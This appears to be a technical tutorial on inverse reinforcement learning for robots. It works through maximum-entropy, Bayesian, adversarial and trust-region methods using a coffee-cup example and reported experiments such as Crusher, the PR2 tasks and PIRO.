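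| Field comparison | Map | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s |
| First | Engineered | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s |
| Second | Learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s |
| Second | Engineered | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s |

In both comparisons, Crusher drove slightly further and faster with the learned map. Two pairs of runs are weak evidence about speed, and the 600 kilometres of driving don't show the effect of the learned overhead costs alone, because Crusher combined them with costs from its own cameras and laser scanners. The deployment does show that a learned reward can replace a hand-tuned one in a working system across varied terrain. But the vehicle and its planner stayed the same, so the deployment tested the reward on new terrain but not with new dynamics.

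### Maximum entropy

Margins rank the paths but don't give the probability that a person will take each one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) returns to feature matching and uses a probability distribution over paths. Many distributions can have the same average features. The method chooses the one with the greatest *entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, so that the model contains no preference that the features don't require.

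Write f̃ for the demonstrated averages. The problem is to maximize −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attaching a vector of multipliers θ to the first constraint and a number c to the second gives

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ)f(τ) − f̃) + c(Σ P(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + c = 0.

Solving for P(τ), and choosing c so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

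P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)) over all paths.

The multipliers are now the reward weights. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and a path whose return is one point higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely. This is the earlier Boltzmann formula applied to whole paths, with the temperature set to 1.

To find θ, the method maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrations, ℓ(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z, which is the model's own average of the features. The gradient is therefore

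∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f(τ)],

the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the averages match. Differentiating again gives minus the covariance of the features, so ℓ has no false peaks in which the climb could get stuck.

For the cup, θ = 0 makes the three paths equally likely, with an average length of 2 metres and an average of 1/3 second above the laptop. The first gradient is

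(1.9 − 2, 0.2 − 0.333) = (−0.1, −0.133).

Both weights should fall. After a step of size 1, the model gives the direct path 33.7%, the detour 34.8% and the wide detour 31.5%. The direct path has actually gained a little, because the new penalty on length helps it slightly more than the small laptop penalty hurts it. The next gradient for laptop time is larger as a result, at −0.137. A few hundred such steps lead to θ = (−1.946, −3.199), which reproduces the demonstrations:

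| Path | Return | exp(return) | Divided by the total, 0.02914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1.946 − 3.199 = −5.145 | 0.00583 | 20% |
| Detour | 2 × −1.946 = −3.892 | 0.02040 | 70% |
| Wide detour | 3 × −1.946 = −5.838 | 0.00291 | 10% |

The first weight means that each extra metre makes a path 7 times less likely, since exp(1.946) = 7. The wide detour is a metre longer than the detour, and the person took it a seventh as often. The second weight means that each second above the laptop makes a path of the same length 24.5 times less likely. The direct path has one such second but is a metre shorter than the detour, so it is 24.5/7 = 3.5 times less likely, which matches their shares of 20% and 70%. The ratio of the weights is 1.64, so a second above the laptop lowers a path's probability as much as 1.64 extra metres of travel.

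The perfect fit isn't evidence for the model, because three shares that sum to one contain only two free numbers, and two weights can reproduce any such shares as long as none is zero. A fourth path would test the model. If it were 2 metres long and spent half a second above the laptop, the same weights would make it one-fifth as likely as the detour, and we could check that prediction against the person's recordings.

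Whether the robot maximizes this reward or samples from the model matters as much as the weights. A robot that maximizes the reward treats the demonstrator's lapses as noise and always takes the detour, whereas one that samples reproduces those lapses and still crosses the laptop 20% of the time.

If all ten recordings had shown the detour, the weights would have no finite best value, because lowering them further would always make the detour slightly more likely. The fit would then need a penalty on weights of large magnitude, and how strongly the robot avoids the laptop would depend on that penalty rather than on the demonstrations.

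The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impossible on a real map. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected features in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts at the end and finds, for each state and action, the total of exp(return) over all continuations. Dividing an action's total by its state's total gives the probability of that action. The forward sweep starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives E_θ[f].

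The derivation is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's probability by the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption suits planning a route on a road map better than carrying a cup of sloshing coffee. Maximum causal entropy is a later formulation designed for uncertain outcomes.

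### A distribution over rewards

Each fit so far ends with one answer, even if other weights explain the recordings almost as well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. It starts with a *prior* P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward was before anyone saw the data, and applies Bayes' rule to the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

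The result is the *posterior*. For the cup, we hold θ₁ at −1.946 and consider three equally plausible values for θ₂. The same exponential formula gives the path probabilities.

| θ₂ | Probability of the ten recordings, in order | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0000019 | 0.5% |
| −3 | 0.00032 | 85% |
| −5 | 0.000056 | 15% |

The data almost rule out −1 but leave −5 plausible. Suppose a shelf now lengthens the shortest way round the laptop to 3 metres, which scores −5.84. The direct path scores −4.95 if θ₂ is −3 and −6.95 if it is −5, and its average over the posterior is −5.23. A planner that maximizes the average therefore sends the coffee over the laptop, while one that plans for the worst of the three candidates goes round. A planner using a single fitted weight of −3.199 would also have sent the coffee over the laptop, but its scores would not have shown that the decision was close.

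Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian approach in 2007. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling procedure that moves through the space of rewards in small random steps and spends more time on rewards that fit the demonstrations well. The method has to plan again for each new reward, because the Boltzmann likelihood depends on the Q-values, the best returns available after each action.

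Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that by working backwards. Going from a reward to its Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to the reward takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)].

If an action has a Q-value of 8, the best next action has a Q-value of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. QVIRL trains a neural network to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with how the Q-values vary together. The same subtraction turns these predictions into a distribution over rewards, using an approximation for the maximum over next actions. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior. The method is called variational because it fits a convenient family of distributions,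 here Gaussian, to the posterior instead of sampling from it.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, as they should, while those from AVRIL, an earlier variational method, contained it only 52% of the time. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, QVIRL's policies scored 71, against 75 for a slower sampling method and −22 for AVRIL. Planning for the worst tenth of plausible rewards brought little benefit. It raised QVIRL's return in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered its return under the true reward from 71 to 67.

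Bajgar and colleagues also used QVIRL for simulated highway driving, where it learned from fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. All the methods, including behaviour cloning, reached the expert's level with three demonstrations, so the task gives little reason to prefer one once a few demonstrations are available. QVIRL also had no exact model of the dynamics in this task and used recorded next states instead. For real vehicles, they cite a 2022 system by Phan-Minh and colleagues that drove in heavy traffic, but such systems generally learn a single reward.

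### Noisy and conflicting demonstrations

Maximum-margin planning handles occasional lapses well. With slack penalized in proportion to its size and a large C, fitting it to all ten cup recordings gives the same weights as fitting it to the detour alone, (−1, −2). The other three recordings only add slack. The method can fail when no path has a majority. If the shares were 35% direct, 45% detour and 20% wide detour, the best fit would be zero for both weights, which is the useless reward that the margin was supposed to exclude. Maximum entropy gives (−0.81, −1.06) for the same shares, a weaker version of the same preferences. Ziebart and colleagues make the general criticism that the margin method works poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

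They compared the methods on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The reward had 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. The models learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of 7,403 others given only the start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
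| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy scored highest on shared distance, but only 6.4 percentage points above a baseline that assumed drivers take the fastest road. The test trips came from the same city and the same group of drivers, so the result is stronger evidence for the noise model than for reusing the learned reward elsewhere.

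The row for choices at each junction gives the likelihood used by most Bayesian methods, which differs from maximum entropy in a way that can distort the weights. Suppose the cup's three paths had equal returns, and the arm first chose between going straight and turning left, then between the two detours. Maximum entropy would give each path a probability of one third. A Boltzmann choice at each junction would give the direct path one half and each detour one quarter. The learned penalty for laptop time would then depend on how the designer had divided the route into decisions. People may really decide one junction at a time, which would make the second model right, but the taxi data favoured the model of whole routes.

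The wide detour raises a different difficulty. No positive cost per metre can make 3 metres better than 2 when nothing else differs, so this recording can only push the cost of length towards zero. Silver and colleagues found many such routes in their experts' drawings, because people give obstacles an inconsistently wide berth. They made three repairs:

- They gave the evidence for raising costs and the evidence for lowering them equal total weight, so that overlong routes could no longer drag down the cost of ordinary ground.
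- They treated each drawing as a corridor and let the planner choose the best path inside it. In one example, this tripled the learned cost of trees that two drawn routes had passed too closely. Corridors that were too wide lost the benefit.
- They discarded moments that fitted far worse than the rest of the same drive, such as those just before a driver discovered a dead end.

All three repairs assume that a small deviation is a mistake, so they would also smooth out a deliberate one, such as keeping the cup well away from the laptop as a precaution.

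Demonstrations pooled from several people may reflect different rewards, which the methods above do not separate. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) fit several maximum-entropy rewards at once, without labels for who recorded each demonstration. Their program alternates between estimating the probability that each reward produced each demonstration and refitting each reward with the demonstrations weighted by those probabilities.

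In the cup example, suppose the current guess is that demonstrations come equally often from a careful group with weights (−2, −5) and a hurried group with weights (−2, 0). A direct path then has a 95% chance of coming from the hurried group, while a detour has a 12% chance. The next fit makes the groups more distinct if the data support it.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid with ten demonstrations from a simulated expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The program also searched for states that were off limits to both experts. It correctly marked the water, but it also marked several harmless squares because neither expert had visited them. An unvisited square may be forbidden, unattractive or just out of the way, and the error would matter if a new task required crossing one of the harmless squares.

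### The cost of repeated planning

The methods also differ in how much planning they need. Feature matching solves the full decision problem once per round. Maximum-margin planning needs one best path per demonstration per round and can use fast route planners such as A*, which search only the promising part of a map. Maximum entropy must account for bad paths as well as good ones, so each gradient step sweeps over all states, actions and time steps. Sampling from a Bayesian posterior repeats the planning for every reward sampled, often thousands of times.

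On a 100-by-100 grid with eight moves and 200 time steps, one maximum-entropy sweep takes about 16 million small calculations, and an ordinary computer can easily run a few hundred sweeps. Ziebart and colleagues had more than 300,000 road segments, so they saved time by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes. However, fitting a reward against good routes alone provides no direct evidence about terrible ones.

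Crusher also needed more planning computation when the costs came from its own sensors, because its picture of the terrain changed as it drove. The team cut each demonstration into a series of moments, and the planner had to produce a new path for every moment in every round. They also had to train with the same planner that the vehicle would use. A planner that penalizes diagonal moves, or widens obstacles to allow for the vehicle's body, produces different paths from the same costs. The learned costs compensate for these details of the planner, so replacing it can change the robot's behaviour even on familiar ground.

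Robot-arm methods can't sweep over every state, because the mug task has 10¹⁹ states and there is no exact model of contact. They use sampled trajectories instead.

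## Fitting the reward when the dynamics are unknown

The maximum-entropy gradient, f̃ − E_θ[f], is the difference between the demonstrated features and those expected under the current reward. Without a model of the dynamics, a planner can't compute the second term, so the robot has to estimate it from its own attempts.

### Estimating the average from attempts

The attempts come from the robot's current policy, while the gradient needs an average over the behaviour that the reward implies. *Importance sampling* corrects the mismatch by giving each attempt a weight. Write R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ and q(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces it. Then

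Z = Σ exp(R(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × exp(R(τ))/q(τ),

so Z is the average of w = exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over the robot's attempts. The same weights estimate the predicted features:

E_θ[f] ≈ Σ wⱼf(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose the cup robot makes ten attempts with a policy that still prefers the direct path, and we use the reward weights fitted earlier, (−1.946, −3.199).

| Path | Attempts | q | exp(return) | Weight of each attempt | Share of total weight |
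|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0.6 | 0.00583 | 0.0097 | 20% |
| Detour | 3 | 0.3 | 0.02040 | 0.0680 | 70% |
| Wide detour | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00291 | 0.0291 | 10% |

The weights turn attempts in the ratio 6:3:1 into the 20%, 70% and 10% that this reward implies. If actions have random outcomes, the outcome probabilities appear in both the model and q and cancel in the ratio, so the only probabilities needed are those of the robot choosing each action.

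The estimate is poor when the policy rarely produces high-reward trajectories. If the arm took the detour one time in 100, ten attempts would miss it 90% of the time, and the estimate would then omit 70% of Z.

*Guided Cost Learning* deals with this by improving the policy while it fits the reward. The ideal q is proportional to exp(R(τ)), and a policy approaches it by maximizing the current reward plus an entropy bonus. Each round has three steps:

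1. Run the current policy a few times and add the attempts to a pool.
2. Update the reward using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, with a limit on how far it may change.

The reward is a neural network, so the derivative of the return with respect to the network's parameters replaces the features. The team also had to add demonstrations to the pool, because otherwise the network could raise the demonstrations' return indefinitely, with no similar trajectories in the pool to offset the increase. Two penalties discouraged rewards that changed abruptly over time or fell during a demonstration.

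In 2016 the team tested the method on a PR2 research robot, which they controlled through motor torques. One task was to slide a plate gently into the right slot of a dish rack. A hand-written cost function for this task had produced a motion that cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot could locate only by camera. People recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the robot by hand. The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, draws all its samples from a fixed distribution.

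| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, keeping its policy | New policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler function | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The plate figures are success rates. The almond figures are the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, and the neural network's figure is an average over two cup positions. Learning took 90 attempts for the plate and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions. Each attempt lasted five seconds, so each case took about 6 to 11 minutes of motion.

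The policy that learned alongside the reward, through all its earlier versions, poured well, scoring 84.7%, but a fresh policy trained on the final reward alone scored only 34%. This drop matters most for reusing the reward. The team concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward explained the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

### The same fit as a classification problem

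*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) shows that guided cost learning is a version of the *generative adversarial network*, a technique best known for producing images. The technique trains a generator, which makes images, together with a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that an image is real. In guided cost learning, the robot's policy is the generator, and the demonstrations are the real examples.

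Let p(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces a trajectory. If demonstrations and attempts are equally common, the best possible discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

The robot can calculate q, so only p has to be learned, and the maximum-entropy model already has a formula for it. Substituting that formula gives

D(τ) = [exp(R(τ))/Z] / [exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

Training this classifier now means adjusting R and Z. The aim is to raise the average of log D on demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) on attempts. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is

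f̃ − Σ (p(τ) + q(τ)) D(τ) f(τ).

The sum is an importance-weighted estimate of E_θ[f] from a pool that is half demonstrations and half attempts, so the classifier's gradient is an estimate of the maximum-entropy gradient.

The policy's objective matches too. If the policy's score for a trajectory is log D − log(1 − D), the denominators cancel and leave R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). This is the return minus the constant log Z, plus −log q(τ), whose average is the entropy bonus.

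### Matching behaviour without a lasting reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed the reward from inside the discriminator and let it be any function of a state and action. With D as the probability that a pair came from the demonstrations (they define it the other way round), their objective is

min over π, max over D: E_{π_E}[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

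H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ was zero in nearly all the experiments. Training alternates between a discriminator step that increases this expression and a policy step that decreases it. The policy step uses −log(1 − D) as the reward.

The justification uses the *occupancy measure* ρ_π(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy visits each state-action pair. Expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) times the reward over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward. Matching occupancy measures therefore extends Abbeel and Ng's guarantee from a few chosen features to all functions of state and action. Ho and Ermon proved that fitting an unrestricted reward by maximum causal entropy and then optimizing it produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Someone who wants only the behaviour can therefore match the occupancy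 measure directly.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. With λ = 0, the policy does best when ρ_π = ρ_E, and D is then 1/2 for every pair that the policy or the expert visits. The reward −log(1 − D) is therefore the same for all those pairs (log 2, or about 0.69), which makes it useless for training another robot.

Saving a discriminator from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem. In the cup example, we can treat the choice of path as a single action and calculate the reward at two points in training.

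| Path | Demonstrated | Early policy | Reward | Later policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20% | 60% | 0.29 | 4% | 1.79 |
| Detour | 70% | 30% | 1.20 | 95% | 0.55 |
| Wide detour | 10% | 10% | 0.69 | 1% | 2.40 |

The early rewards move the arm towards the detour. By the later moment the policy has overshot, and carrying coffee across the laptop receives more than three times the reward of going round it. Each set of rewards corrects the policy as it was at the time, so neither can be used as a record of what the person prefers.

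The method copied behaviour well. On nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's score. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, however. The recordings were deliberately sparse, with about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) remark that cloning is competitive when it has the full trajectories. They also say the method needs up to 25 million steps of practice, which would take two weeks of continuous running at the PR2's 20 commands per second.

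### Keeping a reward inside the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restored the built-in reward, but for single actions instead of whole trajectories. Their method, AIRL, uses the discriminator

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where f is a neural network and π(a | s) is the current policy's known probability of the action. The policy's reward is

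log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

Suppose the discriminator outputs D = 0.8 for an action that the policy chooses 10% of the time. The reward is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, which is positive because the demonstrator appears to take this action four times as often as the robot. The formula for D implies exp(f) = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so f ≈ −0.92, and f − log 0.1 gives the same reward. Once the robot takes the action 40% of the time, D is 1/2 and the reward is zero, but f is still −0.92.

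When training succeeds completely, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in Ho and Ermon's method. Here, that makes exp(f) equal to the expert's policy:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the value of the state under maximum causal entropy, and the difference Q − V is the *advantage* of an action. For the cup, f is −1.61 for the direct path, −0.36 for the detour and −2.30 for the wide detour. These values differ by the same amounts as the maximum-entropy returns calculated earlier, so the preferences remain at the end of training.

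In a task with many steps, the advantage isn't the original reward, because it also contains the later consequences of an action under the training dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the candidate reward, and h is meant to account for later consequences. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the ideal g equals the true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues therefore went on to test g under changed dynamics.

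They also built the whole-trajectory version that Finn and colleagues had described, but it worked only on the simplest task, a pendulum. The single-action version performed about as well as Ho and Ermon's method. With 50 demonstrations, it scored 1,239 on a simulated four-legged "ant", compared with 1,359 for Ho and Ermon's method and 1,538 for the expert. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 1,840, compared with 1,643 for Ho and Ermon's and 1,811 for the expert. Its Half-Cheetah score fell to 892 when the reward could depend only on the state, so a restriction meant to help a reward transfer can reduce performance in the environment where the robot learned.

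### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, and in many tasks it ends as soon as the robot finishes or falls. Standard code gives no reward after that point. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that, as a result, the formula for turning D into a reward affects how long the robot tries to keep going.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Effect on episodes |
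|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Longer |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Shorter |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Often shorter at first |

The third formula can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the robot's poor attempts from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the robot can avoid more of them by ending the episode.

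Their three-state example also applies to the cup. A person lifts the cup and drops it in the bin. The robot lifts it, puts it back, lifts it again and then drops it in. Lifting makes up half of the steps in both cases, so D is 1/2. Dropping makes up half of the person's steps and a quarter of the robot's, so D is 2/3. For putting the cup back, D is close to zero. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.69 for lifting, 1.10 for dropping and about 0 for putting back. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the person's sequence and 2.44 for the robot's. The robot gets a higher total by putting the cup back and lifting it again, even though putting it back earns almost no reward.

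The same bias can make a method look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every input and trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and beat behaviour cloning. But a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly failed completely when trained with the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations.

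The warning sign during training is that episodes lengthen towards the time limit, or get shorter without the task being completed. Repeating the run with a constant D is an easy way to check how much of the score comes from the learned reward.

The fix is to add an *absorbing state*, which the robot enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator also scores this state, in both the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, so ending the episode is no longer worth zero by default. If waiting there earns 0.69 per step, two steps of waiting earn about 1.4, while putting the cup back and lifting it again earns only 0.69. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned its tasks from the human recordings.

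### Discriminators that separate the data too easily

At the start of training, a capable discriminator can classify the robot's steps with near certainty. If D is 0.001 for a poor action and 0.0001 for a terrible one, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of about 0.001 and 0.0001, a difference so small that it barely affects the policy. The discriminator's accuracy then stays near 100% while the robot stops improving. Starting with a cloned policy doesn't solve this, because the new discriminator is still random and its rewards quickly spoil the policy.

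That last finding comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. They varied more than 50 design choices, including the usual ways of restraining a discriminator:

- A *gradient penalty* adds a term such as (‖∇D‖ − 1)² to the discriminator's loss, so that its output can't change too sharply between similar inputs.
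- *Spectral normalization* limits how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference.
- *Dropout* randomly blanks inputs and internal units during training, and *weight decay* keeps the network's weights small.

Spectral normalization did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both common in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest tasks, agents reached excellent results without any of these, but an unregularized discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which gives the policy time to catch up.

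A discriminator can also rely on details that have nothing to do with the task, such as the rhythm of a person's pauses. The robot may then do the job well and still receive low rewards. Orsini and colleagues found signs of this on the two tasks with human recordings, opening a door and hammering a nail. On those tasks, regularization helped more, and the robot did better when the discriminator was smaller or ignored actions. When the demonstrations came from a trained policy, including actions usually helped. The people could stop whenever they liked, but the robot always had to continue for 200 steps, so the two probably moved at different speeds. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured the robot's performance and not which details the discriminators used. Either way, limiting the inputs to what the task needs is a sensible precaution.

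The best reward formula also depended on the source of the demonstrations. The log D − log(1 − D) reward did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the first penalizes the robot too heavily for visiting states that the human demonstrator never visited, which the robot sometimes cannot avoid. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but they give reason to doubt benchmarks that include no human demonstrations.

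The remaining standard fix is to keep the robot's past steps in a *replay buffer* and train both the policy and the discriminator on all of them. Kostrikov and colleagues combined this with a gradient penalty and absorbing states, and needed about a tenth as much practice on average. Replay also keeps old failures among the discriminator's negative examples, so the robot can't return to them for a high reward.

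However, replay conflicts with the theory because the discriminator now compares the demonstrations with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Importance weights would correct this, but Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that training still worked. The mismatch is more serious for someone who wants the reward, because AIRL's formula for D contains the current policy's π(a | s). Orsini and colleagues found that including this term significantly hurt performance, mainly with a policy-training algorithm that learns from old data. But the term gives f its meaning, so replay can undermine the recovery of a reward even when it makes imitation more efficient.

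These repairs haven't made the approach reliable on real robots. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) still uses a gradient penalty and replay, and an adapted version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method never succeeded in that paper's tests on robots.

### Fitting the reward and policy together

Other methods avoid the contest by tying the policy to the reward, so that maximizing a single objective, ℓ, improves both. This objective is the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions under the policy that is optimal for the current reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou et al., 2025) shows that several methods that seem different all maximize ℓ, usually with extra terms.

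*Inverse soft-Q learning* trains a single network for Q and reads off both the policy and the reward:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The second line is the subtraction QVIRL uses, with a soft maximum in place of the ordinary one. The basic objective is the demonstrations' return under r, minus V at the starting state. When the terms are added along a demonstration, each V(s′) cancels against the V of the next step, leaving the sum of Q − V, or log π. Behaviour cloning maximizes the same quantity, so any difference between the two methods must come from the extra terms, which limit the implied reward, for instance by discouraging high rewards for actions that nobody demonstrated. The method is efficient, but its reward depends on V(s′) and therefore on the training dynamics, which Chen and colleagues consider a drawback for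 transfer.

*Successor-feature matching* goes back to matching average features and does not train a classifier. A state's successor features are the discounted sum of features that a policy is expected to collect from that state onward. At the starting state, they equal Abbeel and Ng's μ(π). The learner changes its policy to bring its predicted successor features closer to the expert's.

A third approach, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, keeps a separate reward network. It alternates one small improvement to the policy with one gradient step on the reward. The step size is a matter of judgment, and a bad choice makes the fit worse. In the cup example with all weights at zero, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is −1.10. A gradient step of size 1 raises it to −1.07, but a step of size 100 lowers it to −1.70.

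*Trust-region reward optimization*, which Chen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is designed to rule out such steps. It takes the policy that is optimal for the old reward, π_old, and holds it fixed while considering a new reward. The stand-in for ℓ is

ℓ_old(θ) = J(π_E) − J(π_old), with both returns measured under the new reward.

Chen and colleagues proved that

ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − Cε,

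where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair and C is a constant. The two sides are equal when the reward doesn't change. Choosing the θ that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't make ℓ smaller, and the fit to the demonstrations never gets worse from one round to the next. The proof requires a finite number of actions, a bounded reward and a perfectly optimized policy in every round.

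Followed exactly, the procedure never changes the reward, so its guarantee holds trivially. If no reward changes by more than ε, neither policy's return can change by more than ε/(1 − γ), so ℓ_old can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The published C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ), so the penalty always exceeds the gain. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, C is about 2.7 billion, while the largest possible gain is 200 per unit of ε. Even a much smaller C would guarantee only the fit to the demonstrations, and many wrong rewards fit them.

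Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large to use. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a penalty that grows when the reward changes by more than a target amount and shrinks when it changes by less. PIRO also measures the change only on sampled data and improves the policy for a few rounds instead of fully optimizing it. The theorem doesn't cover this version, so the only support for it is experimental.

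The PIRO experiments covered nine simulated tasks, with five runs each. The pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen, had ten expert trajectories, and each of the other tasks had one. The table shows average scores for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Ho and Ermon's method | AIRL | Inverse soft-Q | Maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
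| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Pen | 1,063 | 44 | −9 | −594 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO had the highest score on every task except Hopper. Its lead over the adversarial methods is hard to interpret, because some of them did far worse here than in earlier studies. In the paper that introduced AIRL, it nearly matched Ho and Ermon's method, but that test used 50 demonstrations rather than the one used here. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results from adversarial training on Ant, Walker, Hopper and Half-Cheetah with 11 demonstrations. Maximum likelihood, the method most similar to PIRO, is a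 fairer comparison for the new step rule. PIRO beat it by 1% to 18% on the five running and walking tasks, with slightly more computing time per round.

The gains were larger on the maze and pen tasks, where most methods barely learned anything, but PIRO still reached only about a quarter of the expert's score on the pen task, which used recorded human demonstrations. All nine tasks were simulated, and Chen and colleagues warn that PIRO may be limited where practice is expensive, because it needs fresh attempts from the current policy.

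## Running the procedure on a physical robot

Practice is much harder on hardware than in a simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists slow interaction, laborious resets, equipment wear and safety risks among the reasons large-scale random exploration is generally impractical on real robots. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it fits a reward and a policy at once. Every change to the reward makes the robot's estimates of which actions earn high reward partly out of date, so it has to practise more to correct them. Published methods often needed thousands of attempts. At about 20 seconds per attempt, 3,000 attempts take about 17 hours for one run of one task.

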